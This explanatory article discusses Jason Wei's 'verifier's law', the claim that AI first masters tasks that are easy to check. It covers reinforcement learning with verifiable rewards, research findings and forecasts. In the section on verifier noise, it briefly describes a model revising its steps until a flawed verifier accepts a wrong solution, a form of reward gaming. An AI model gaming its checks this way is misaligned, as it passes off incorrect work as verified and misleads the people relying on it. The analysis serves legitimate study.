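# Verifier's law: Jason Wei's claim that AI first masters the tasks that are easy to check

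## What does verifier's law say, and where does the idea come from?

Verifier's law is the claim that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train an artificial intelligence (AI) to do the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei stated the law in a short blog post of 15 July 2025, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Forecasters have since used the law as a rule of thumb for guessing which abilities will arrive soon. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put forward a close variant in November 2025 (Willison, 2025).

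Wei was the first author of the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to reason step by step by showing it worked examples with their intermediate steps. He later worked on the reasoning model o1 at OpenAI and moved to Meta in the month he published the post. He left Meta in November 2026 to become chief scientist of Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026).

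The law concerns reinforcement learning (RL), one stage in training a language model. A model first learns by imitation, predicting the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing. Developers of reasoning models then add a stage in which the model gets problems to solve, as Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. In this RL stage, the model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Whatever produces the score is the verifier, which may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a person or a second model. When the score comes from an automatic check of correctness rather than from human preference, researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Wei treats the ability to check solutions to a task as equivalent to the ability to set up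 RL on it, and the rest of his argument depends on that equivalence.

### Solving and checking

Wei starts with what he calls asymmetry of verification, the gap between how hard a task is to solve and how hard a proposed solution is to check. A sudoku puzzle takes many trials to fill in, but a quick look along the rows, columns and boxes confirms a finished grid. Similarly, finding an answer in BrowseComp, a test of web research that Wei helped develop at OpenAI, may take visits to hundreds of websites, while confirming it may take a few direct searches.

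Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again, and understanding someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. For some tasks, checking a solution takes longer than proposing one. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and someone can think up a diet of only bison and broccoli in a moment, but testing it on a population takes years.

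The diet comparison differs from the sudoku one in a way that Wei doesn't mention. For sudoku, he compares the effort of checking a grid with the effort of finding a correct one. For the diet, he compares the effort of checking with the effort of naming any diet, good or bad. Producing a diet known to be healthy would require running the trials too. This last group is distinctive because candidates are easy to produce but the good ones are hard to tell from the bad.

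Preparation can move a task along this scale, and Wei counts this among the most important points about the asymmetry. The final answer to a competition maths problem is hard to judge for someone who has not solved it, but trivial to judge with an answer key. On LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, a thorough set of tests can check a submission in seconds, so nobody has to read it. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the marking of "Name a Dutch soccer player", but many valid answers will not be on it.

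In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes a problem that comes with its own check, such as a coding task with the tests included, from a set of problems that someone can mark only with privileged information, such as the true answers. An answer key normally exists because someone has already solved the problem, so training against it is useful if the skill carries over to problems that have no key. A model can work directly on a problem that comes with its own check, even when no human knows the answer.

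### The five criteria

Wei breaks "verifiable" down into five properties. The examples in the table are partly his.

| Criterion | What it requires | A task that meets it | A task that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Filling in a sudoku grid | Writing a moving poem |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Writing a small program that has tests | Devising a healthy diet |
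| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Answering maths questions that have a key | Writing reports that one expert must read |
| Low noise | The score tracks real quality closely | Writing a proof for a proof checker | Writing code that has only a few tests |
| Continuous reward | Solutions to one problem are easy to rank | Packing shapes into the smallest space | Answering a question that is right or wrong |

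His example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size, which Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on. Everyone agrees that a smaller container is better. A computer can instantly confirm that the pieces fit without overlapping, and it can check thousands of arrangements at once. The measured size is exactly the quantity to be reduced, and any two valid arrangements can be ranked. The check can show that one packing is better than another, but showing that a packing is the smallest possible would take a mathematical proof.

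Wei himself relaxes the fifth property. Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) mark each answer right or wrong, and he suggests averaging those marks over many examples to get a graded score. The average shows whether a model is improving, but it does not meet the original criterion because it does not rank two wrong answers to the same problem.

### Three claims in one post

The law as usually quoted has two parts, and Wei adds a further claim later in the post. Quite different evidence would count against each of the three.

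Wei's first claim is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". "Proportional" here means only that one rises with the other, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity and no rule for combining the five criteria into a single number. Forecasters often infer that AI will master easy-to-verify tasks first, which also requires assuming that other things are equal. They often aren't, because a task that is somewhat awkward to check may be much simpler than one with a perfect answer key, or have far more money and data behind it. Wei comes close to the same inference when he expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check, but he is describing levels of ability there, not the order in which AI masters tasks.

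In the second claim, Wei predicts that AI will solve all tasks that are "possible to solve and easy to verify". He gives no date, and no unsolved task can refute the prediction, because a defender can always say that AI will solve the task later or that it is impossible to solve.

The third is narrower and riskier. In July 2025, Wei wrote that he believed any solvable problem with all five properties "will be solved in the next few years", a forecast that could be proven wrong fairly soon. But when nobody knows whether a problem has a better solution than the existing one, a failure to find one could still be explained by saying the problem wasn't solvable.

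As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most benchmarks AI researchers have proposed are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four criteria, and that one that didn't would struggle to catch on. The second observation weakens the first as evidence. If researchers mostly adopt benchmarks that are easy to check, the solved ones will be easy to check whether or not the law is true, and there will be few hard-to-check ones to compare them with.

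### P versus NP

P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, is also about the gap between solving and checking. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a computer can check quickly, given a suitable proof. For example, a completed grid is a proof that a partly filled sudoku grid, of any size, has a solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but have no quick general method of solution.

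Wei addresses the apparent conflict between that expectation and his prediction that AI will solve everything solvable and easy to check. He does so in a passage headed "Relation to P = NP", which appears in the version of the post on the blog page that opens with *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*. He writes that his rule doesn't specify how long the AI would take to solve a problem. He adds that it also covers tasks outside computing, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction or the car shape with the fastest quarter-mile time, provided that people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale.

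Both answers have weaknesses. A promise that AI will solve a problem is of little use for the hardest cases if it sets no limit on the computing needed. The programmer Alperen Keles has raised this objection using the factoring of large numbers, where multiplication confirms an answer but no known shortcut finds one. The catalyst example depends on a fast, cheap measurement, which nobody has yet built for much of chemistry and engineering.

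Two versions of the post circulate, one using the name "verifier's law" and the other "verifier's rule". Only the "rule" version includes the passage on P versus NP, which is certainly Wei's because that version is on his own blog. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, reposted the "rule" version with a dateline of 15 July. Nothing in either text shows which he wrote first. Apart from the name, the definition of the law, the five criteria and the three claims are the same in both.

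### Forerunners

More than twenty years earlier, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had proposed a "verification principle" in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001): an AI can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it "can verify that knowledge itself". He used chess as one example. Many early chess programs followed advice that programmers had written for each kind of position, and as the rules piled up they interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, searched ahead, so it could confirm for itself that a move led to a good position. But it still relied on people for its method of scoring positions, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own. Sutton's main target was large hand-built databases of facts. Their builders could enter that birds have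 wings, but the system could not check whether this was true.

Sutton wanted the AI to check its own knowledge, because a system that relies on people for corrections can grow no larger than people can oversee. An answer key or a test suite written by engineers would not meet that requirement, but it is enough for Wei. Sutton also treated verification as necessary for an AI to build up knowledge, while Wei claims that if a task is solvable, being easy to check is sufficient for AI to master it eventually. Wei does not mention Sutton in the post.

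Wei links to a March 2025 essay by Keles, *Verifiability is the Limit*, which is about programmers rather than training. Keles argued that a programmer can have a language model write code but cannot hand over the checking, only move it to another level. If the model also writes tests, someone still has to confirm that they match what the programmer wanted. He used this to explain why language models seemed so much more popular for the visible part of a website than for the server behind it. A person can judge a page by looking at it, but checking a server requires preparing inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. He offered this explanation as a hypothesis, based on anecdotes about what programmers were using.

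Near the end of the essay, Keles comes close to Wei's second claim. He tentatively expects language models to succeed in every domain with a "perfect oracle", meaning feedback that always gives a correct-or-incorrect verdict, as in a game or a programming contest. He adds that virtually no useful area of software has one. Both men therefore think reliable checking lets AI succeed, but Wei looks forward to a world in which AI solves anything measurable, while Keles expects most real software to lack such a measure.

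### Do language models show the asymmetry?

Sudoku is easier for people to check than to solve, but that isn't necessarily true for language models. Two research groups tested this in 2025. Both used models that had already finished training, so their results address whether checking is easier than solving, but not whether that difference makes training easier.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran 37 models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. The models solved problems and also judged whether solutions were correct, without seeing the true answers. To measure how much the judging helped, the researchers imagined a solver that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the verifier's precision, the share of the answers it accepts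 that are correct. They therefore defined

verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy.

For example, if a solver is right 40 percent of the time and 70 percent of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the predicted gain is 30 percentage points. In trials that allowed up to ten attempts per problem, the actual improvement followed such predictions closely.

The gains were higher for sudoku, two sets of school mathematics problems, and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. They were lower for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and for questions that test knowledge. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check, while a matrix product has no such shortcut. However, a randomised test devised by the computer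 scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s can check a matrix product with much less work than a full multiplication. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product with high probability. A model that checks the product by redoing the arithmetic gains nothing from this test, so how verifiable a task is depends on the verifier's method as well as on the task.

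In the same experiments, models gained little from judging their own answers, whatever the task, and gained most when a model from a different family judged them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's. A model that has just failed to solve a puzzle can therefore check its answer poorly, even if the puzzle is easy to check in principle.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured effort more directly by counting how often a model called its web-search tool. They had three openly released Chinese models both find answers and check proposed ones, using the same tools and changing only the instructions. For BrowseComp, they randomly sampled 100 of its roughly 1,200 questions. One question asks for a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a famous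 record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. A solver has to search through many series, while a checker has to look up only one. The table gives the average number of calls for finding an answer, followed by the average for checking one. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese-language counterpart to BrowseComp, and GAIA is a test for general AI assistants.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5 | K2 | Qwen3-2507 |
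|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

On BrowseComp, searching took between 2.5 and 4.2 times as many calls as checking. On GAIA, where the models needed far fewer searches, the gap was smaller, and for K2 there was almost no gap. If anything, the BrowseComp figures understate the difference, because they count the calls for each candidate answer, including wrong ones. A single run of GLM-4.5 answered only 16 to 27 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the settings, so each correct answer took several times 75 calls.

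Zeng and colleagues then used these checks, which take little compute, to improve GLM-4.5's accuracy. Taking the model's most common answer from eight runs gave an accuracy of 35.7 percent. Increasing the number of runs to 32 took about 560 more calls per question and raised accuracy to 40.8 percent. Keeping the original eight runs and having the model check their answers raised it to 45 percent with about 100 more calls.

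## Why would an easily checked task be easier to train?

According to Wei, a neural network learns most when a task meets his five criteria, because training can then adjust the network many times and use a lot of information for each adjustment. A single step of RLVR shows what each criterion contributes and why a model can fail to learn a task even when the check is perfect.

### One step of RLVR

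In a common form of RLVR, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight or sixteen. The verifier scores each attempt, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then compares each score with the average for that group of attempts. The usual formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, where the scores came from a second model rather than an automatic check:

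advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The software adjusts the model to make an attempt's text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

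If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. The model learns nothing from the problem, although the verifier judged every attempt accurately. With this formula, a model learns only from problems it solves in some attempts but not all.

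### What the five criteria contribute

The faster a check runs, the more attempts a developer can score. One machine can run a one-second test 86,400 times a day, while a month-long trial gives one result every 30 days. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the set 20 times with eight attempts per problem each time, or roughly 1.2 million attempts in total. One machine running a one-second test would need about two weeks to check them all.

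Checking many attempts at once shortens this, which is why Wei lists scalability separately. A hundred machines could do the same checks in a little over three hours. But parallel checking can't fully make up for slow checks. Chen and colleagues' run had 140 steps, and each step starts from the model the previous step produced. If each trial took a month, the run would take almost 12 years, even with all the trials in a step running at once.

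Noise in the verifier does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17 percent of the rewarded answers are correct. If the model solved the problem half the time, about 95 percent of the rewarded answers would be correct.

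A verifier can also make more errors in use than its measured error rate suggests. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learned verifier may be accurate on randomly chosen solutions and still be unsafe to use repeatedly. If a model keeps replacing whichever step the verifier rejects, it may eventually find a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. RL creates a similar risk because it makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts.

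A continuous reward helps when every attempt fails. Suppose none of eight programs passes all ten tests in a suite, but one passes five and the others pass three each. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the best program's advantage is about +2.65, the same as for a lone correct answer. The advantage depends only on how attempts compare within the group, so a slightly better failure can guide the model as strongly as a success.

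Objective truth keeps the adjustments consistent, whereas two graders who disagree about a poem may push the model in opposite directions. But agreement about what is correct may also help for a reason unrelated to RL. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. An arithmetic question fully determines its answer, so its ceiling is 1. A request for the best poem has a lower ceiling, however large the model, because the answer depends partly on the reader's taste. On this account, models would do better at many checkable tasks even without RLVR, so their success there is weaker evidence for Wei's explanation than it seems. However, the ceiling doesn't account for how much computation a task takes, so it can't explain why some fully specified tasks remain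 hard.

### What a verifier cannot supply

A verifier can recognise a correct solution, but the model has to produce one first. If its pass rate (the share of attempts that the verifier accepts) is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight attempts includes a success only about 0.8 percent of the time, so about 124 of every 125 groups give the model nothing to learn from. With 1,000 attempts per group, the chance rises to about 63 percent, but each group takes 125 times as much compute. At a pass rate of 1 in a million, even 1,000 attempts include a success only about 0.1 percent of the time. Two tasks with equally good answer keys can therefore be very different to train. Wei's five criteria cover only how a task is checked, so they leave out the model's starting pass rate.

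A model can learn something from a group of attempts that all fail if developers change the training method. Chen and colleagues scored each correct attempt +1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting the group's average. Training on eight failures then makes the model less likely to repeat them, but still gives it no correct attempt to learn from.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then went back to ordinary RLVR. On average across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Both versions used a verifier, so the verifier doesn't explain the difference. The teacher supplied solutions that the models had not found for themselves.

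### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If a model learns mainly from its own successes, RLVR might only make it do more often what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this by comparing the base model (before RL) with the trained version on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates which problems a model can solve at all, given many attempts.

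Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR improved accuracy on the first attempt, but that base models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

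*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test that gave a base model and its trained version 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 problems and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team cancelled a planned longer run as a result. However, 30 problems is a small sample, and the team had not tried the recipes designed for prolonged RL.

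To see which parts of an answer RL changes, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model solve 120 competition problems but replaced its next token (a word or piece of a word) with the RL-trained model's wherever the two differed, at about 4 percent of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution itself, given the right tokens at a few points. But one early word can change everything that follows, and it took RL to produce the trained model's choices.

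The best evidence that RLVR can teach something new comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They limited the length of its answers so that solutions applying one rule at a time would not fit on harder problems. Before RL, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts by combining several rules into one valid step. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, not on the steps in between.

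Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task, simplifying logic circuits, with Qwen3-4B, an openly released language model. At four levels where one-step-at-a-time solutions were too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before this training, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut on seven of nine circuits, though its training had never required that shortcut. However, all of this built on simpler operations the models already knew. When the small model's earlier training included too few chains of simplifying steps, RL never reliably produced the shortcuts.

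Chen and colleagues found that during the same run of ordinary RLVR, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total fell. They reason that a problem with a pass rate of one in eight is practically certain to be solved at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on it can't raise pass@256 but does make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

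These experiments suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but can build new ones when the model already has the component skills. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suits the task. Most of the experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the balance may differ in the leading laboratories' far larger models. Much of Wei's first claim holds even on the sceptical reading, since turning an occasional success into a dependable one is a large practical gain, but on that reading the base model's abilities matter as much as the check.

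### Searching for one solution with AlphaEvolve

A verifier can also guide a search without training the language model. Wei's leading example is the system introduced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs any program and gives it a numerical score. A language model writes variations on the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for more variations.

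For many mathematical problems, each program is itself a search method. The evaluator gives it a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to the language model can therefore start a search that tries millions of candidates with little compute.

In Wei's hexagon problem, the score is the side length of the outer hexagon. The previous record was 3.9434, which R&D World credits to a 2015 packing by the independent geometer Maurizio Morandi. AlphaEvolve reduced it by about 0.3 percent, to 3.9301. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) report in *ImprovEvolve* that conventional optimisation software later reached 3.9249, and that their own system, which also has a language model write search programs, reached 3.9245. AlphaEvolve's packing was a record but not the best possible. The conventional software's result shows that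 a quick, graded check helps older methods as well as AI.

Wei sums up this kind of work as "train=test". Normally, researchers train a model on some problems and test it on others, because a model that had only memorised the training answers would be useless. But someone who wants a better packing of 11 hexagons doesn't need the method to work on anything else, so overfitting, or fitting one case too closely, does no harm. A more general method can still be a bonus. The program that ImprovEvolve developed for 11 hexagons also found record packings for 12, 15 and 16.

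Google DeepMind (2026) reported that it regularly uses AlphaEvolve outside mathematics too, in designing its AI chips. But when Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, they found that it excels when the score is smooth enough for it to improve a solution by small steps ("hill-climbing"), and sometimes struggles otherwise.

### Factoring and "verifiable progress"

Keles made a similar point in November 2025 with his example of factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to give a number. A wrong answer gives no indication of how wrong it is. In games and programming, by contrast, comparing two attempts can show which was better and why. Keles concluded that "verifiable progress" matters, not just a verifiable result.

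When a model tries to factor a number, a score based on how far its product is from the target can favour the worse guess. For example, 8,633 is 89 × 97. The guess 79 × 109 gives 8,611, which is only 22 too low, but both factors are wrong. The guess 89 × 101 is 356 too high, but one of its factors is right. Dividing 8,633 by 89 would show that 89 is correct, but it would also give the other factor and so solve the problem.

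One reply is that Wei's fifth criterion already requires graded rewards. Factoring fails that criterion, so his first claim implies it should be harder to train than a task that meets all five, and his forecast for "the next few years" doesn't cover it. This answers much of the objection. "Verifiable progress" is in effect a stricter version of the fifth criterion, and it is an improvement because the 8,633 example shows that a ranking is useful only if better-ranked answers tend to lead towards a solution.

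Wei weakens this reply by accepting an average of pass-or-fail marks as a continuous reward. Such an average measures the model's overall performance but gives no partial credit on any one hard problem. If the model fails a problem a thousand times, its average on that problem is zero, and its successes on other problems don't show which failed attempt came closest. Those successes can help indirectly if what the model learns from easier problems raises its pass rate on the hard one.

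*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much partial credit can matter. The researchers used programming puzzles, written in an invented notation, that a model with 4 billion parameters never solved in 128 attempts each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed brought some early progress, but it soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles, then it improved abruptly and eventually solved all of them. Partial credit helped the model reach its first successes, and pass-or-fail training made them reliable. There is no known comparable warm-up for factoring.

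The other reply to Keles is that Wei's second claim covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Whether this excludes factoring depends on what "possible" means. Trying every candidate would eventually find the prime factors of any whole number above 1. In that sense factoring is possible, so the claim predicts that AI will eventually solve it. If "possible" means possible with a realistic amount of computing, nobody knows whether factoring very large numbers qualifies.

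Knowing that a task has an answer doesn't settle whether it is possible in practice. Someone could multiply two secret 300-digit primes and publish only the product. The two factors would exist, and anyone could check them instantly, but if AI never found them, a defender of the law could still call the task impossible in practice.

The claim can be refuted only if someone sets a deadline and can show that a task is practical before AI has done it. Tasks that people already perform are known to be practical. If AI still couldn't do one of them by the deadline, despite a fast and accurate check and a serious attempt at training, that would count against Wei's claim. For open problems, where the prediction is most exciting, there is usually no way to show in advance that a practical solution exists.

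## What forecasts has it produced, and how have they fared?

In a 2025 talk to the Stanford AI Club, Wei doubted that AI would suddenly become superhuman at everything, a scenario that forecasters call a fast takeoff, and expected it to improve at very different rates on different tasks. According to a summary of the talk, *AI in 2025*, he guessed that AI could automate AI research by 2027, while repairing plumbing and styling hair would remain "probably very hard for AI".

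Besides tasks that are easy to verify, Wei expected faster progress on tasks that are digital, easy for humans or rich in data. Another summary, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, explains that AI can still improve quickly at a task with little existing data if the task has one clear metric, because a model can produce its own data by practising against that metric. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by playing against itself.

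Wei's guesses depend heavily on predictors other than ease of checking. A repaired pipe is fairly easy to check for leaks, so verifier's law alone would make plumbing look promising for AI. Plumbing looks hard because it is physical. AI research is digital but harder to check, because many experiments are slow and expensive and researchers disagree about which directions are worth pursuing. If AI masters research before plumbing, that will support Wei's view that digital tasks are easier for AI more than it supports verifier's law.

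### Karpathy's version

A few months after Wei's post, Karpathy argued in *Verifiability* that the best predictor of whether AI will automate a job is how verifiable the work is. In the 1980s, he says, the best predictor of automation was whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping, because programmers had to write every rule by hand. He argues that verifiability has replaced it because developers can now specify an objective and use training to find a program that meets it.

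Karpathy's test is whether an AI can practise the task. The AI must be able to start again after each attempt ("resettable"), make many attempts ("efficient") and receive an automatic score for each one ("rewardable"). Wei's five criteria are all about the check, whereas two of Karpathy's three are about the attempts. Karpathy's test therefore explains the plumbing example better, since a robot learning to mend pipes needs a new broken pipe every time, however quickly someone can check the repair. Karpathy is also less strict about what counts as a score. His examples of verifiable tasks include increasing the time people spend watching videos, which has no correct amount but can be measured by a computer.

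Wei expected AI to progress rapidly in maths and code, possibly beyond the best human experts, and to lag in creative and strategic work. Some of the progress in maths had already happened, since AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025, but surpassing the best experts was still a forecast.

### Greenblatt's numbers

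In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quantified the advantage of checkable tasks in a post on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The post uses the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

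Greenblatt estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and he thought even a ratio well above 100 was plausible. He thought the horizon was two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

He estimated that, as of 1 March, the horizon for the easily checked tasks was between a month and several years if the AI could spend about as much as the human work would cost. He expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. At 90 percent reliability, he expected only hours or days. At the start of the year, METR's suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, so a horizon of decades would be very hard to confirm.

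His evidence included a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Anthropic's model Claude had written almost entirely by itself. He had also set AI agents to work on two projects that he thought would each take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor.

He gives two reasons why checks help so much. AI companies can use them as rewards in training and to compare versions of a model. The model can also write tests while it works, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat until the budget runs out. A bad decision does little harm if a later test exposes it.

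Only the first of these reasons is Wei's, and Greenblatt's impression from working with the models is that the second matters more. He compares tasks that the model can check itself, tasks that only its developers can readily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. A check that only developers can run can still guide training, so on Wei's account it should give a large advantage over having no good check. Greenblatt thinks the advantage is much larger when the model can run the check itself. His evidence is not experimental, but it suggests that forecasters should ask who can run the check as well as whether one exists.

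He also found that AI's judgment, its ability to make good decisions when the right choice isn't obvious, was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. One of his trials was an AI research problem that was easy to check with few resources, but the existing solution was already well optimised. The AI made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. A good check therefore helped much less when the task needed a new idea.

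These findings led Greenblatt to raise his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. Little of that work is both easy to check and free of new ideas, so the increase doesn't follow from verifier's law alone. He also raised his estimate because of how far recent models had exceeded his expectations, and because AI engineers might speed up the rest of the research.

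### Checkable or divisible?

The factor of 20 could have another cause. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, argued in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that very long tasks are often collections of shorter ones. A school maths test may take most of an hour but consist of 100 questions that take 30 seconds each. Similarly, a software project that takes several people a month each may be a set of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, an AI could finish a year-long project without facing the kind of difficulty that a year of continuous thought involves.

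Cotra's post appeared in March, before Greenblatt's, and she saw the same pattern. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On some "extremely well-specified" software tasks, she thought AI agents had already passed a hundred hours. Those tasks were also easy to divide and easy to test, so the agents' success can't show which property mattered most.

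Greenblatt accepts part of this. He says checks help most when a model can improve its work in small steps, and software that runs on many machines is much harder to build that way. Separating the explanations would require comparing tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in how easily they divide. Mathematics may be a useful place to look, because Cotra suggests that a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year may be doing a genuinely year-long task.

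Anyone using verifier's law in 2025 would have predicted the direction of Greenblatt's gap, but the law gave no way to predict its size. Greenblatt also expected a gap but underestimated it by a factor of five.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is unusually easy to check for such a famous result. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

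On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables, found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can reverse it. One of its three polynomials is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

This equals 0 at (0, 0, −1/4), at (1, −3/2, 13/2) and at (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Each of the other two polynomials also has the same value at all three points. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle. Other people published computer checks on the day of the announcement.

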